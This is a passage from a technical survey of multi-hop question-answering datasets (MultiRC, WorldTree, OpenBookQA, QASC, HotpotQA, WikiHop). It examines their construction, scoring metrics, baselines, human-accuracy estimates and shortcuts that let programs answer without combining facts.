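Another weakness of F1m is that the scoring code published by the Cognitive Computation Group, the team behind MultiRC, gives a program a precision of 1 on any question where it accepts no options. A program can raise its F1m this way without reading anything. On the development set, accepting every option gives an F1m of 61.0, which corresponds to an average precision of about 0.44. If the program accepted nothing on a random quarter of the questions and everything on the rest, its average precision would rise to about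 0.58 and its recall would fall to 0.75. By this calculation, its F1m would be about 65.

### Accepting every option

F1a also rewards a program that accepts too much. If p is the share of options that are right, a program that accepts all of them has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

F1a = 2p / (1 + p)

Using the dataset's averages, p is 2.58 / 5.44, or 47.4%, which gives the F1a of about 64 mentioned earlier. Khashabi and colleagues' best trained program scored 63.5 on the test set.

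No blind strategy does better than accepting every option. A program that accepts a random fraction t of the options has a precision of p, the fraction of options that are correct, and a recall of t. Its F1a is 2pt / (p + t), which rises with t and is highest when the program accepts everything. Khashabi and colleagues used a coin toss for each option as their lower bound, and it scored 47.6 on the test set. Treating that as the score for knowing nothing would overestimate what every other program had learned.

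Accepting every option scores slightly lower in practice than calculated. Wang, Yu and colleagues list 59.9 on the development set. In SuperGLUE, a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer scores 61.1 on MultiRC's test set. It must be accepting every option, since rejecting them all would give an F1a of zero. A score of 61.1 implies that about 44% of the options in that test set are right, fewer than the 47.4% in the dataset's averages.

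The remaining three-point difference comes from the questions in each set. The development set, for example, has 4,848 options in the Hugging Face copy, or 5.1 per question, compared with 5.44 in the paper. The measured figure of about 61 is better for judging test scores, and by that figure the trained program scores only two or three points above a strategy that ignores the text.

### People and the first programs

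To estimate human performance, Khashabi and colleagues had four native English speakers answer questions and combined their judgements. The combined answers scored 84.3 on F1m and 81.8 on F1a on the test set, and 86.4 and 83.8 on the development set. The code repository lists a higher human F1a of 86.3 on the development set, possibly because the group combined the four judgements differently there. In that version, people found 91% of the right options, and 82% of the options they accepted were right, so they accepted wrong options more often than they missed right ones.

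The researchers compared people with several programs. One used a search engine to find sentences that shared words with both the question and the option, and scored the option by how well the best one matched. Another was a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that learns a weight for each feature of the input. Its features were the lengths of the texts and the words that the paragraph, question and option had in common, so it had almost no information about word order or grammar. In the table below, the test score for accepting every option comes from SuperGLUE, whose test set differs from the one used for the other three.

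| Solver | F1m, development | F1a, development | Exact match, development | F1a, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every option | 61.0 | 59.9 | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Search engine, using MultiRC's paragraphs | 64.3 | 60.0 | 7.5 | 53.9 |
| Logistic regression | 66.5 | 63.2 | 11.8 | 63.5 |
| People | 86.4 | 83.8 | 56.6 | 81.8 |

The search engine did no better on F1a than accepting every answer, and on the test set it did worse. It looks for one sentence at a time, so it should do badly if the questions need several sentences. But a low score can have other causes, so this one does not prove that they do.

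Exact match, the share of questions on which every option is judged correctly, separates the programs more clearly. On the development set, the logistic regression scored 11.8% and accepting every option scored 0.8%, so the regression had learned something even though the two were only 3.3 points apart on F1a. People scored 56.6%. Exact match is a strict measure because one mistake makes the whole question count as wrong. Someone who judged 90% of options correctly, with mistakes scattered at random, would get every option right on only 59% of five-option questions.

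Khashabi and colleagues also tried two stronger programs of the time, one that had been the best on science and biology exams and a neural network built for SQuAD. They concluded that state-of-the-art programs did not exceed 60 and presented the gap between that and the human score as evidence of the dataset's difficulty. The gap is real, but a program could get most of the 60 points without reading. On the test set, accepting every answer gives an F1a of about 61, and people score about 82. Multee, the entailment program from 2019, scored 70.4, a little under halfway between the two.

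SuperGLUE reduces the problem by averaging F1a with exact match. Marking every option correct scores about 31 on this average and people score about 67, a gap of 36 points, compared with 21 on F1a alone.

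## WorldTree: written explanations for science exam questions

For WorldTree, Jansen and colleagues took exam questions written for schoolchildren and wrote down the facts that lead to each right answer. They wanted to give programs examples of good explanations to learn from. Earlier programs had learned to explain their answers without such examples. Each question has four answer options and no passage, so they couldn't check whether a single sentence of a passage was enough to answer it, as MultiRC's builders did.

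### Questions and tables of facts

The researchers started with 2,201 questions for grades 3 to 5, taken from standardized exams in 12 US states and from a testing organization that licensed its questions. None of the questions depended on a diagram. The researchers estimated that about 20% needed specialized knowledge, such as spatial or mathematical knowledge, that was hard to express as short facts. They set these aside and wrote explanations for the remaining 1,680. WorldTree therefore has few questions like the one in MultiRC about Dirk Diggler's age, which requires subtracting one year from another.

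Each fact is a row in one of 62 tables, each covering one kind of relation. The taxonomy table, for example, includes "water is a kind of liquid". The table of changes has separate columns for the process name, what changes, and the states before and after. Extra columns hold linking words, so a program can also read each row as a sentence. About 78% of the explanations use at least one row from the taxonomy table and 61% at least one from the synonym table, but only 17% use the table of causes. Much of the collection is therefore knowledge that an exam writer would take for granted.

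Every fact in an explanation must share a word with the question, the answer or another fact in the same explanation. The facts form an explanation graph, in which each fact is a point and a line joins any two that share a word.

### The four roles

Jansen and colleagues labeled each fact in an explanation with one of four roles. Their example question is "Which occurs as the kinetic energy of water molecules increases?", and the correct answer is that liquid water becomes water vapor.

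| Role | Purpose | Facts in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Gives the principle that the question tests | As a molecule's kinetic energy increases, temperature increases. Boiling means changing from a liquid into a gas by adding heat energy. |
| Grounding | Connects the principle to the things in the question | Water is a kind of liquid. Above 100 degrees Celsius, water is a gas called water vapor. |
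| Background | Adds information that the inference doesn't need | Matter is made of molecules. |
| Lexical glue | Connects two different wordings | To add means to increase. Temperature is a measure of heat energy. |

The explanation begins with the first central fact, that more kinetic energy means a higher temperature. Since temperature is a measure of heat energy, heat energy increases too. Boiling happens by adding heat energy, and the other glue fact connects "adding" with "increasing". The grounding facts identify water as the liquid and water vapor as the gas. OpenBookQA's builders later collected central facts of this kind for their book.

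The explanation has a gap because its facts imply that boiling requires added heat, but not that adding heat always makes water boil. Water warmed from 20 to 30 degrees has faster molecules but stays liquid. The option is correct because it is the best of the four, but the explanation doesn't mention the other three.

The background fact in this example satisfies the shared-word rule because it contains "molecules", although nothing else in the explanation depends on it. The glue facts are there mainly because the rule requires them, and Jansen and colleagues called lexical glue an artificial category.

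### How much to explain

The detail an explanation needs depends on its reader, as the forest-fire question showed. Jansen and colleagues chose to write very detailed explanations because they expected programs would need that detail to learn from them. They did not go all the way down to first principles because writing everything out would have taken too much work.

This choice partly determines how many hops a question appears to have. In an earlier project, explanations for 432 elementary science questions averaged four facts, while WorldTree's average 6.3. One fact about bark may be enough for a teacher, and by that standard the forest-fire question isn't multi-hop. MultiRC's builders checked whether people could answer its questions with less information, but WorldTree's explanations show only that the annotators found several facts worth writing down.

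### Checking the explanations

Each annotator trained for about 60 hours. To explain a question, they identified what it was testing, searched the tables by keyword and added a row when a fact was missing. Their software drew the graph as they worked, so they could see which parts were still unconnected. Most explanations took five to ten minutes to write and about five more to review. The annotator who wrote an explanation checked it twice, then made the changes a second annotator suggested.

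Dataset builders usually test their labels by having two people work independently and measuring how often they agree. Jansen and colleagues explained that this is difficult for WorldTree because one answer can have many correct explanations, the same fact can be worded in several ways, and annotators may disagree about how much detail a five-year-old needs. A low agreement score could therefore result from careless work or from two good but different explanations.

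To make annotators more consistent, WorldTree used reviews and a search tool that displayed existing explanations of similar questions, which annotators could borrow from. This probably made the corpus more uniform, but uniform explanations aren't necessarily correct, because annotators who copy an explanation also copy its gaps.

### How often facts recur

The explanations use 3,686 different rows, which appear in an average of 2.9 explanations each. Of these rows, 1,535 appear in more than one explanation. The most common, "an animal is a kind of organism", appears in 89.

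Because explanations share facts, each new question needs fewer new ones. Jansen and colleagues drew random subsets of the questions, counted the different facts that their explanations used and fitted a curve to the counts. If Q is the number of questions and R the number of different facts, the curve is

R = 434 + 5,426 × (1 − e^(−0.00054Q))

At 1,680 questions, the curve gives about 3,670 facts, close to the true number. By then each new question adds about 1.2 facts, compared with 2.9 at the start. The curve levels off near 6,000 facts, at around 10,000 questions.

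But a curve of this form always levels off, so a good fit to 1,680 questions is weak evidence that the amount of knowledge needed also levels off. The researchers also warned that their estimate covers only existing kinds of exam questions. A question about photosynthesis in an oak could instead be about an orchid or a peach tree, and each variation would need its own grounding facts.

They also estimated how many explained questions a program would need if it built new explanations by adapting old ones. With about 500 questions, 80% would share at least one fact with another question. Reaching 80% would take about 2,500 questions for two shared facts and at least 20,000 for three.

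### The second version

Xie, Thiem and colleagues (2020), in *WorldTree V2*, extended the corpus to middle-school questions with about 1,000 more hours of work.

| Feature | First version, 2018 | Second version, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| School grades | 3 to 5 | 3 to 9 |
| Explanations | 1,680 | 5,114 |
| Facts in the store | 4,950 | 9,216 |
| Facts used in at least one explanation | 3,686 | 7,737 |
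| Tables | 62 | 66 |
| Average facts per explanation | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Estimated facts needed for all such exams | About 6,000 | 14,000 to 25,000 |

Later descriptions of the second version give different sizes. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) lists 82 tables and 4,376 questions. The question count is probably lower because duplicates were merged. An organizer of a contest that used the corpus, posting as dustalov (2020) in the *Multi-Hop Inference Explanation Regeneration (TextGraphs-14) Forum*, explained that the official release merged explanations that different annotators had written for the same question, which made the corpus about 14% smaller. The release also reorganized the tables, which may explain the higher table count.

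One of the new questions is about petrified palm trees found in rock near glaciers, and the right answer is that the climate there was once tropical. Its explanation has seven facts. Some are scientific, for example that a plant once lived where its fossils are found. Others are everyday knowledge, for example that palm trees usually live in tropical areas.

The second version dropped the background role. An average explanation has 2.4 central facts, 1.6 grounding facts and 1.3 glue facts, so nearly a quarter of its facts only connect different wordings. Xie and colleagues aimed to make the explanations meaningful to a five-year-old but didn't test whether they succeeded.

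The larger corpus also showed how uncertain the first estimate of the total number of facts had been. The old curve predicts about 5,500 facts for 5,114 questions, but the new explanations used 7,737. Part of the difference must come from the harder middle-school material. Xie and colleagues also found that several curves fitted their data almost perfectly but gave very different totals, so they published a range.

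They argued that WorldTree's questions have an advantage over those in other multi-hop datasets, whose writers composed questions to fit facts they were given. WorldTree's questions come from real children's exams, so the wording of a particular fact didn't influence their phrasing.

### Shared words and semantic drift

A program can look for an explanation by starting with the words of the question and moving from fact to fact through shared words. But facts that share a word can be about different subjects. A program working out whether apples are fruit might pick up a sentence about Apple computers, and one reasoning about how plants grow might pick up a sentence about seed funding for a company. Chains of facts tend to go off topic as they get longer, which researchers call semantic drift.

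Jansen (2018), in *Multi-hop Inference for Sentence-level TextGraphs*, measured how common this is. He used 14 elementary science questions and three collections of sentences: 1,364 from the earlier project's explanations, 2,503 from two exam study guides, and about 849,000 from Simple English Wikipedia. He treated two sentences as connected if they shared a noun, verb or adjective. People then rated how likely each sentence was to help explain the right answer. For a question about why peach trees have flowers (to attract bees for pollination), they gave a high rating to a sentence about flowers containing pollen and eggs, and rated one about the lifespan of a worker bee as off topic.

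Jansen then looked at pairs of sentences in which one shared a word with the question, the other shared a word with the answer, and the two shared another word with each other. The table shows how often both sentences in such a pair were useful.

| Collection | Both rated highly useful | Both rated at least possibly useful |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation sentences | 13.4% | 21.0% |
| Study guides | 3.0% | 6.6% |
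| Simple Wikipedia | 0.04% | 0.3% |

Even among sentences written for explanations, most pairs linked by a shared word were of little use. A larger collection covers more topics but also contains many more unhelpful pairs. Requiring two further shared words instead of one raised the proportion of highly useful pairs in the study guides to 12.5%, but cut the number of pairs from about 8,100 to 1,262.

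Chains of three sentences were rare. Jansen found only 268 possible middle sentences in the study guides and Simple Wikipedia combined, and people rated 3.5% of them as at least possibly useful. He used this figure to estimate the chance of a useful chain of four facts from the study guides:

0.038 × 0.115 × 0.035 × 0.035 ≈ 1 in 187,000

The first two numbers are the shares of useful sentences among those that share one word with the question and with the answer. The calculation assumes that a useful sentence is no more likely to connect to another useful one than to a useless one. This assumption predicts that 0.4% of pairs would be useful, but Jansen measured 6.6%, so the figure of 1 in 187,000 is probably too pessimistic. It also describes joining sentences by chance, and a program that takes meaning into account could do much better.

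A theoretical result is consistent with this. *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections* (2019) proves that a program can reliably tell whether two concepts are connected over a few hops if the language has little noise, such as ambiguous words and missing facts. With moderately more noise this becomes impossible, even over distances that are short relative to the size of the network.

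Xie and colleagues tried to control drift with 344 templates for common kinds of inference, which restrict where a shared word may occur. In the template for changes of state, the starting state in one fact must match the state of the substance in another. "Melting means changing from a solid to a liquid" can therefore be combined with a fact about ice, which is a solid, but "freezing means changing from a liquid to a solid" can't be combined with a fact about steam, which is a gas.

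### Whether the facts entail the answer

The annotators avoided much of this drift because they knew the right answer and chose facts that led to it. But knowing the answer can also make it easy to miss gaps in an explanation.

In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) translated explanations into formal logic and judged whether the answer followed. In their WorldTree sample, 39% of the explanations were valid arguments, 12% with no unnecessary facts and 27% with some.

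The most common fault, found in 39% of the sample, was a missing but plausible premise. One question asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is an inherited characteristic and the environment affects acquired characteristics. To reach the answer, the reader must take this to mean that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics, and must also assume that anything affected by a change in the environment is affected by the environment itself.

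The figures are rough. The researchers describe a sample of 100, but the WorldTree percentages correspond exactly to counts out of 49. When two annotators judged the same explanation, they chose the same category 70% of the time. The test is also stricter than textual entailment, because a typical reader would supply the missing premises in the bean question without noticing. This strictness is more reasonable for WorldTree than it would be for MultiRC, since WorldTree's explanations were meant for a reader who knows very little.

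Valentino and colleagues also found that 27% of the sampled explanations didn't show why the right option was better than another plausible one. This matters in a multiple-choice exam, where several options may be partly true.

In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate 100 WorldTree explanations into logic, and software called a theorem prover to search for a proof of each answer. The prover verified between 0% and 9% of the explanations as written, depending on the model and the method of translation. When a proof failed, the language model revised the explanation and the prover tried again, up to ten times. With these revisions, the best combination of model and method verified 73%.

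The low initial rates partly reflect translation errors. With GPT-4o, improving the method raised the share verified from 2% to 9% for the same explanations. The 73% figure is for explanations that the language model had rewritten, so it doesn't measure the quality of the annotators' work. It does suggest that many of the gaps were small enough to repair.

### Many good explanations

Jansen, Smith and colleagues later asked three experienced science teachers to rate facts from the second version on a scale from irrelevant to core. Two teachers rated most facts. For each question, the teachers rated the facts in the written explanation and others that language models had selected as promising.

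The teachers rated 98.5% of the facts in the written explanations as relevant and 14% as extra detail that could be left out. The true share of such extra facts is probably higher, because the researchers had removed most of the synonym facts before the rating.

They also found about 80,600 relevant facts that the written explanations had left out, or roughly 18 per question. They rated 7,245 of these as core, compared with 8,579 core facts in the explanations. These totals are somewhat high because the researchers averaged the two ratings and rounded up. The teachers gave the same rating 61% of the time, and their disagreements were mostly about how much detail an explanation needs. A program that uses none of the facts in WorldTree's explanation may therefore still have reasoned well.

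## OpenBookQA: one given fact and one the reader must supply

Mihaylov and colleagues designed OpenBookQA to fall between WorldTree, where a program receives none of the facts in the explanations, and MultiRC, where it gets everything in one paragraph. They modeled it on open-book exams, in which students may consult a textbook or notes. Such exams are meant to test how well students apply the material to a new situation more than how much they have memorized.

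WorldTree's annotators had marked 2,287 facts as central to at least one explanation. Mihaylov and colleagues built their book from the 1,326 that seemed general enough to apply to several situations. The dataset has about 4.5 questions for each fact in the book.

### Writing and filtering the questions

Each crowdworker saw a random core fact and thought of a piece of common knowledge that would combine with it to give a new true statement. The worker then turned that statement into a question and its answer, and added three wrong options. In the steel spoon question, the word "metal" connects the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the options.

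Software checked that each question's four options either all had at most three words or all had at least four. It also checked that no option contained words such as "not" or "except", which can cause simple programs to answer wrongly.

Two programs then answered the question, and if either was correct, the worker had to edit the question and try again. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) describes both programs. The retrieval solver searches a large collection of sentences for the question combined with each option, and picks the option with the highest-scoring match. The word-association solver links everyday words to a list of 5,000 scientific terms, and picks the option that these terms connect most closely to the question. The worker also had to confirm that the three best sentences from the retrieval search were not enough to answer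 the question.

This filter has a similar purpose to MultiRC's one-sentence check, but passing it is weaker evidence that a question needs two facts. The retrieval solver can fail because a wrong option shares more words with some sentence, even if another sentence in the collection states the answer.

Five new workers then answered each question, and it stayed in the dataset if at least four got it right. Of 8,140 questions, 2,183 (27%) failed. The researchers also shuffled the options, because workers had put the right answer first in 69% of the questions. Finally, an expert filtered the development and test sets, which have 500 questions each, but not the 4,957 training questions.

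The filter probably lowered the scores of other existing programs too, not only that of the entailment program that got 24.4%. The retrieval solver scores zero by design when it uses its usual collection of sentences. Three other science-exam programs, which had not trained on OpenBookQA, scored 17.9% to 23.4% on the test set. Because of the filter, these scores are weak evidence of how well the programs reason.

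### Patterns of inference

Mihaylov and colleagues described the reasoning behind some questions as formal patterns. One question asks for the most likely effect of acid rain on an aquatic environment, and the right option is a decrease in plant life. The core fact is that acid rain harms water quality, and the second fact is that worse water quality reduces aquatic life. The pattern is

causes(x, y) and causes(y, z) ⇒ causes(x, z)

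where x is acid rain, y is worse water quality and z is a loss of aquatic life. The reader must also know that aquatic life includes plants, a step the pattern leaves out. The wrong options are more plant growth, more fish, and cleaner and clearer water. All three are improvements, so someone who knew only that acid rain is harmful could choose correctly without either fact.

Another pattern replaces a word with its definition. For example, the moon's surface contains many craters, and craters are large cavities caused by explosions, so the moon's surface contains such cavities.

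The linking term has to be in the right place in the supplied fact. In *What's Missing*, Khot and colleagues discuss a question about what can make a liquid disappear. Its core fact is that a liquid that disappears has probably evaporated. Heat causes evaporation, so heat is a right answer. Evaporation leads to rainfall, but rainfall doesn't make liquid disappear. A program that only looks for a connection between the core fact and an option will find one for both heat and rainfall.

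### Counting the facts

Mihaylov and colleagues checked how closely the finished questions followed their plan by writing down the knowledge needed to answer each of 100 training questions. In 21 of them, the core fact wasn't necessary. For example, a worker given the fact that clouds produce rain asked whether clouds on a rainy day are low, white, small or gray, which anyone who has seen a rainy day can answer. With a sample of 100, the true share among all training questions could be from about 14% to 30%. It may be lower in the test set, which experts reviewed.

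The other 79 questions needed an average of 1.16 extra facts each. Most of these facts were simple, such as what an object is made of or what category it belongs to.

Khot and colleagues looked for reasoning gaps in 75 questions. In 44%, the reader needed a fact to connect the question to the core fact. For example, the reader has to know that Kool-Aid is a liquid to apply a fact about liquids to a question about Kool-Aid. In 86%, the reader needed a fact to connect the core fact to the answer, so at least 30% had both gaps. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 1.16 extra facts per question. If every question needed at least one, at most about 16% could need more than one. The samples are small, and the two groups may have counted differently.

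As in WorldTree, the number of facts a question needs depends on how finely one divides the knowledge. One OpenBookQA question asks what a magnet will stick to, and the answer is a belt buckle. Khot and colleagues pair it with the core fact that metal is sometimes magnetic, so the reader has to supply only the fact that belt buckles are made of metal. But *Improving Question Answering with External Knowledge* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) lists four facts for the same question: magnets attract magnetic metals, iron is always magnetic, belt buckles are often made of iron, and iron is a metal.

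The workers' notes of the second facts are too unreliable to settle the matter. Mihaylov and colleagues published them as optional data and warned researchers not to treat them as the correct missing facts.

Khot and colleagues had the same difficulty when they again asked workers to write the missing facts. Workers often restated the core fact or bypassed it. One question asks what a hawk in the desert may occasionally enjoy, and the answer is a reptile. The core fact is that hawks eat lizards, but a worker wrote that hawks hunt reptiles that live in the desert, which answers the question by itself. The researchers got cleaner results by splitting the task in two. Workers first picked out the key words in the core fact, then chose a relation between those words and the answer from a short list that included "made of" and "causes". This worked only for questions with short answers, which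 make up a little over half of the dataset.

A program may also be unable to find a suitable pair of facts in existing text. In *Learning to Explain*, Jhamtani and Clark (2020) searched 17 million science-related sentences for pairs that might together support the right answer to each test question. They kept the two best-ranked pairs for each question, 998 in all, and crowdworkers judged 9.5% of them valid, so at most about 95 of the 500 questions had a valid pair. A better search might have found more, but the right facts may not have been in the collection.

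### How well people do

Mihaylov and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 92% from the answers that five workers gave to each question during filtering. This is a problem because they had already used those answers to decide which questions to keep. If they had kept only the questions that all five workers got right, the human score would have been 100%, however hard the questions were.

To estimate the true score, they assumed that each question q has some unknown probability p(q) that a randomly chosen worker would answer it correctly. Human accuracy is the average of p(q) over all questions, and the estimate is the share of the collected answers that were right. With 500 questions and five answers each, the test set has n = 2,500 answers. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from the true value:

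Pr[estimate > true accuracy + t] ≤ exp(−2nt²)

For t = 0.03, the right side is exp(−4.5), or about 1%. The researchers therefore subtracted three percentage points to be safe, lowering the estimate from 94.7% to 91.7% on the test set and from 92.3% to 89.3% on the development set.

This correction allows for chance but doesn't remove the effect of choosing the questions. If people had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, about 53% of the questions would get at least four right answers out of five, and 86% of the answers to those questions would be right. Subtracting three points would still leave the estimate 13 points too high.

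Mihaylov and colleagues argued that a set of very hard questions would be unlikely to pass the filter. They also collected new answers, which are better evidence because they weren't used to choose the questions. Five workers answered each of 100 random questions from the training, development and test sets, and scored 88.6%, 90.2% and 91.6%. The test result is almost the same as the corrected estimate.

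### Supplying the missing facts

Mihaylov and colleagues supplied the facts to separate the problem of finding them from that of using them. Their program, a small neural network, took in the question, the options and the supplied facts, and chose the option that best matched the question given those facts. They trained each version five times and averaged the scores. *Careful Selection of Knowledge to solve Open Book Question Answering* (Banerjee, Pal and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with BERT-Large, the larger version of Google's language model BERT.

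| Facts supplied | Neural network, 2018 | BERT-Large, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 60.4% |
| Core fact | 55.8% | 74.4% |
| Core fact and second fact | 76.9% | 92.0% |

The scores without any facts are already far above the 25% expected from guessing, partly because the options themselves give away clues.

In the 2018 experiment, the core fact added about 6 points and the second fact another 21. Mihaylov and colleagues also replaced the worker's second fact with facts retrieved automatically from general collections. The score was 56.3% with WordNet, a database of relations between words, and 53.7% with part of ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts. The retrieved facts added almost nothing, so finding the right fact was a large part of the difficulty.

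With both facts, the 2018 network still scored 15 points below people. The unreliable notes may have contributed, but BERT-Large scored as well as people with the same kind of notes, which suggests that most of the gap was due to the network's weakness. The 2018 network got wrong a question asking for an example of data collection. It was given the facts that measuring is an example of collecting data and that interviews are used to collect data. It chose "Deleting case files on the computer" with over 99% confidence, although "speaking with a witness" was an option.

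Banerjee and colleagues also built a system that had to find the facts itself, and it scored 72.0%, 20 points lower than with the facts supplied. It first turned the question and each option into a statement and looked for similar core facts in the book. It then searched a larger collection for the words that appeared in only one of the two, the statement or the core fact, since these were likely to mark the missing link. For example, one statement was that a red-tailed hawk looking for prey would probably swoop down on a gecko, and the core fact was that hawks eat lizards. The search returned "Every gecko is a lizard."

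Retrieving more facts did not make the answers more accurate. When the system retrieved two core facts for each option, the facts for the correct option included the right one in 293 of 500 questions, and accuracy was 66.2%. With ten core facts per option, they included the right one in 405 questions, but accuracy was 65.2%. The extra facts often supported wrong options. On a question about which animal eats plants, the system retrieved a sentence about leopard geckos eating insects, and this raised the score of the wrong option, "leopards".

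These results show that finding the facts is hard, but not that a program given both facts combines them. Workers knew the right answer when they wrote the second facts, so these facts often mention it. A program might pick the steel spoon because the second fact contains the word "steel", without using the core fact. Testing programs with only the second fact would help to measure this, but neither group reported such a test.

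BERT-Large's 92.0% also probably came partly from knowledge it already had, since many of the supplied notes were incomplete and about a fifth of the questions didn't need the core fact. Supplying text makes less difference to a model that knows more. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small language models on other question sets with and without a passage containing the answer. On one set, the passage multiplied the accuracy of the smallest models by 2.4 on average and that of the largest by 1.9.

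### QASC: recording both facts

Three of the four researchers who built OpenBookQA later helped build QASC, a dataset that avoids some of these problems. Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019) pointed out that it is unclear how many extra facts an OpenBookQA question needs, or whether any existing source contains them. QASC includes 9,980 questions, a collection of 17 million sentences, and a record of which two sentences each question combines.

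A worker received one of 928 science facts, 356 of them from WorldTree, and searched the collection for a second fact that shared an important word with it. The worker combined the two into a new statement without the shared word, then turned that statement into a question. For example, the facts that differential heating of air produces wind and that wind is used for producing electricity led to the question "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?", with the answer "electricity production". "Wind" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a program has to work out that it is the link.

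This also makes the facts hard to find. When Khot and colleagues searched for the words of the question and the answer, both facts were among the top ten sentences for only 2.9% of the questions. A two-step search, which searched again using new words from the first sentences it found, raised this to 44.4%.

The first version of QASC had four options per question, all written by workers, and a BERT program with the two-step search scored 86.4% on it. The researchers then expanded each question to eight options, taking the new wrong options from the right answers to unrelated questions and choosing those that most often fooled two BERT programs. The score fell to 72.9%. Because the new options are right answers to other questions, a program can't reject them just for sounding unlike an answer to a science question. A program that picks the option least like the others scored 50.2% on OpenBookQA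 but 18.0% on QASC, where guessing gives 12.5%. People scored 93% on QASC.

A drawback of this method is that some of the borrowed options make no sense with the question. One question asks what forms caverns by seeping through rock, and its options include "Something with a head, thorax, and abdomen", which a person can reject immediately.

The stricter process didn't ensure that every question needed both facts. Khot and colleagues checked 50 questions from the final dataset and found seven that a reader could answer with one fact and four that used neither, together 22% of the sample. OpenBookQA's 21% isn't directly comparable because it counts only questions that didn't need the core fact. Including questions that needed the core fact but no second fact would raise it.

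Because QASC records both facts, researchers can tell when a search has missed a valid pair. Jhamtani and Clark retrieved up to ten pairs for each QASC question, and crowdworkers found no valid pair for 24% of the questions, although the collection should contain at least one for each. A program trained to rank the pairs put a valid one first for 54% of the questions. This rose to 82% when they added the recorded pair to the candidates, so most of the program's failures came from the search.

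## HotpotQA and WikiHop: multi-document questions with answers in the text

QASC's builders had to record the facts behind each question so that others could check a program's search. HotpotQA and WikiHop are easier to check because nearly every answer appears word for word in the supplied paragraphs. In 2019 and 2020, four groups tested whether programs needed to combine paragraphs, and each found that many of the questions could be answered without doing so.

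### Writing HotpotQA

Yang and colleagues first tried giving crowdworkers arbitrary sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, but most sets had too little in common for a sensible multi-hop question. They then turned to hyperlinks, since a link between two articles usually means their subjects are related. A program collected the links in the first paragraph of every English Wikipedia article, and workers received the first paragraphs of two linked articles.

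The bridge entity is the subject that connects the two paragraphs. To find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader learns from one paragraph that the singer is Thom Yorke and finds his date of birth in the other. Many links make poor bridges. Articles often link to countries they have little to do with, for example, and workers find it hard to write questions about technical subjects such as the internet protocol IPv4. The researchers therefore limited the bridges to articles in 591 categories that they had checked by hand.

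About a quarter of the tasks were comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. The worker received paragraphs about two items from one of 42 lists of similar things. Some comparison questions have yes-or-no answers, which makes them harder to answer from one paragraph. For example, the paragraph about Iron Maiden is enough to answer which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC is from the UK, but a reader needs both paragraphs to answer whether the bands are from the same country.

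Workers also marked the supporting sentences, as in MultiRC, but nobody checked whether a single sentence could answer each question. Yang and colleagues instead sorted the questions by difficulty. They sampled questions from the most productive workers, and if most of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph, they put all of that worker's questions in an "easy" part of the training set. They then trained a program on the remaining questions. It answered 60% of them correctly and confidently, and they labelled these "medium" and the rest "hard". The development set and both test sets have 7,405 questions each, all of them hard.

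The HotpotQA paper's program scored 59.0 F1 on the test set, and people scored 91.4 on a sample. In a second version of the task, the program had to search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, and its score fell to 34.4. The drop was much larger for bridge questions than for comparison questions, which usually name both articles the program has to find.

Yang and colleagues also read 100 development and test questions and judged that six could each be answered from a single paragraph, but later researchers found many more such questions.

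### Building WikiHop from a database

Welbl and colleagues generated WikiHop's questions automatically from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India). Removing the object turns a triple into a question, and WikiHop leaves its questions in this form instead of rewriting them as English sentences. An earlier dataset, WikiReading, had already paired such triples with the Wikipedia article about the subject. Welbl and colleagues discarded every triple whose answer appeared in that article, so that a program would have to find it in other documents.

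A program then searched for the answer by following links. In the Mumbai example, it starts from the article about the gardens, which mentions Mumbai and the Arabian Sea, and moves to the articles about those two places. The Mumbai article mentions India, and the Arabian Sea article mentions India, Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. These four countries become the candidate answers because each is the country in some other WikiReading triple. The first paragraphs of the articles along the way become the text. The program followed chains of up to three articles and dropped the question if it never reached the right answer. It also removed from the candidates any other answer that Wikidata listed as true for the same question, but this catches every such answer only if Wikidata's list is complete.

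Chen and Durrett later described annotators following these links, but people only checked samples of what the program had produced.

The automatic method introduced two regularities that a program could exploit. In most of the questions about countries, the answer was the United States. Welbl and colleagues removed articles about the United States and limited every answer to at most 0.1% of the dataset. Certain articles also tended to appear with certain answers. When the text included the article about London, for example, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom, whatever the question. A program that used only such pairings answered 74.6% of the questions correctly. The researchers discarded every question containing an article and answer that had occurred together more than 20 times, which cut the training set from about 528,000 questions to about 44,000. The same program then scored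 36.7%.

They then showed crowdworkers a sample of questions with the right answer and the chain of articles leading to it. Where a majority of the three workers agreed, the answer followed from the text in about 60% of cases, was likely in 14% and did not follow in 26%. Of the questions whose answers followed or were likely, workers thought 44% needed only one article. One such question is about the citizenship of Witold Cichy. The intended chain leads from Cichy to the town where he was born and then to Poland, but the article about Cichy already describes him as a Polish footballer.

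By these figures, only about 41% of the questions have an answer that the text supports and that takes several articles to find. This figure is rough because the workers didn't agree closely, but it is near the 45% that the researchers found when they examined 100 questions themselves. They also made a smaller test set of questions that had passed both checks. People scored 85% on questions validated this way and 74% on unfiltered ones.

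### The single-sentence test

Chen and Durrett reasoned that if a question needs several sentences, a program that considers each sentence separately shouldn't be able to find the answer. Their test has four steps.

1. A neural network converts the question and each sentence into lists of numbers, called vectors, without using any information from the other sentences.
2. The program gives each sentence a score for how well it fits the question.
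3. It picks the sentence with the highest score.
4. The pick counts as correct if the sentence contains the answer.

In the simpler of their two programs, the score of sentence i is

Sᵢ = hᵢᵀ W q

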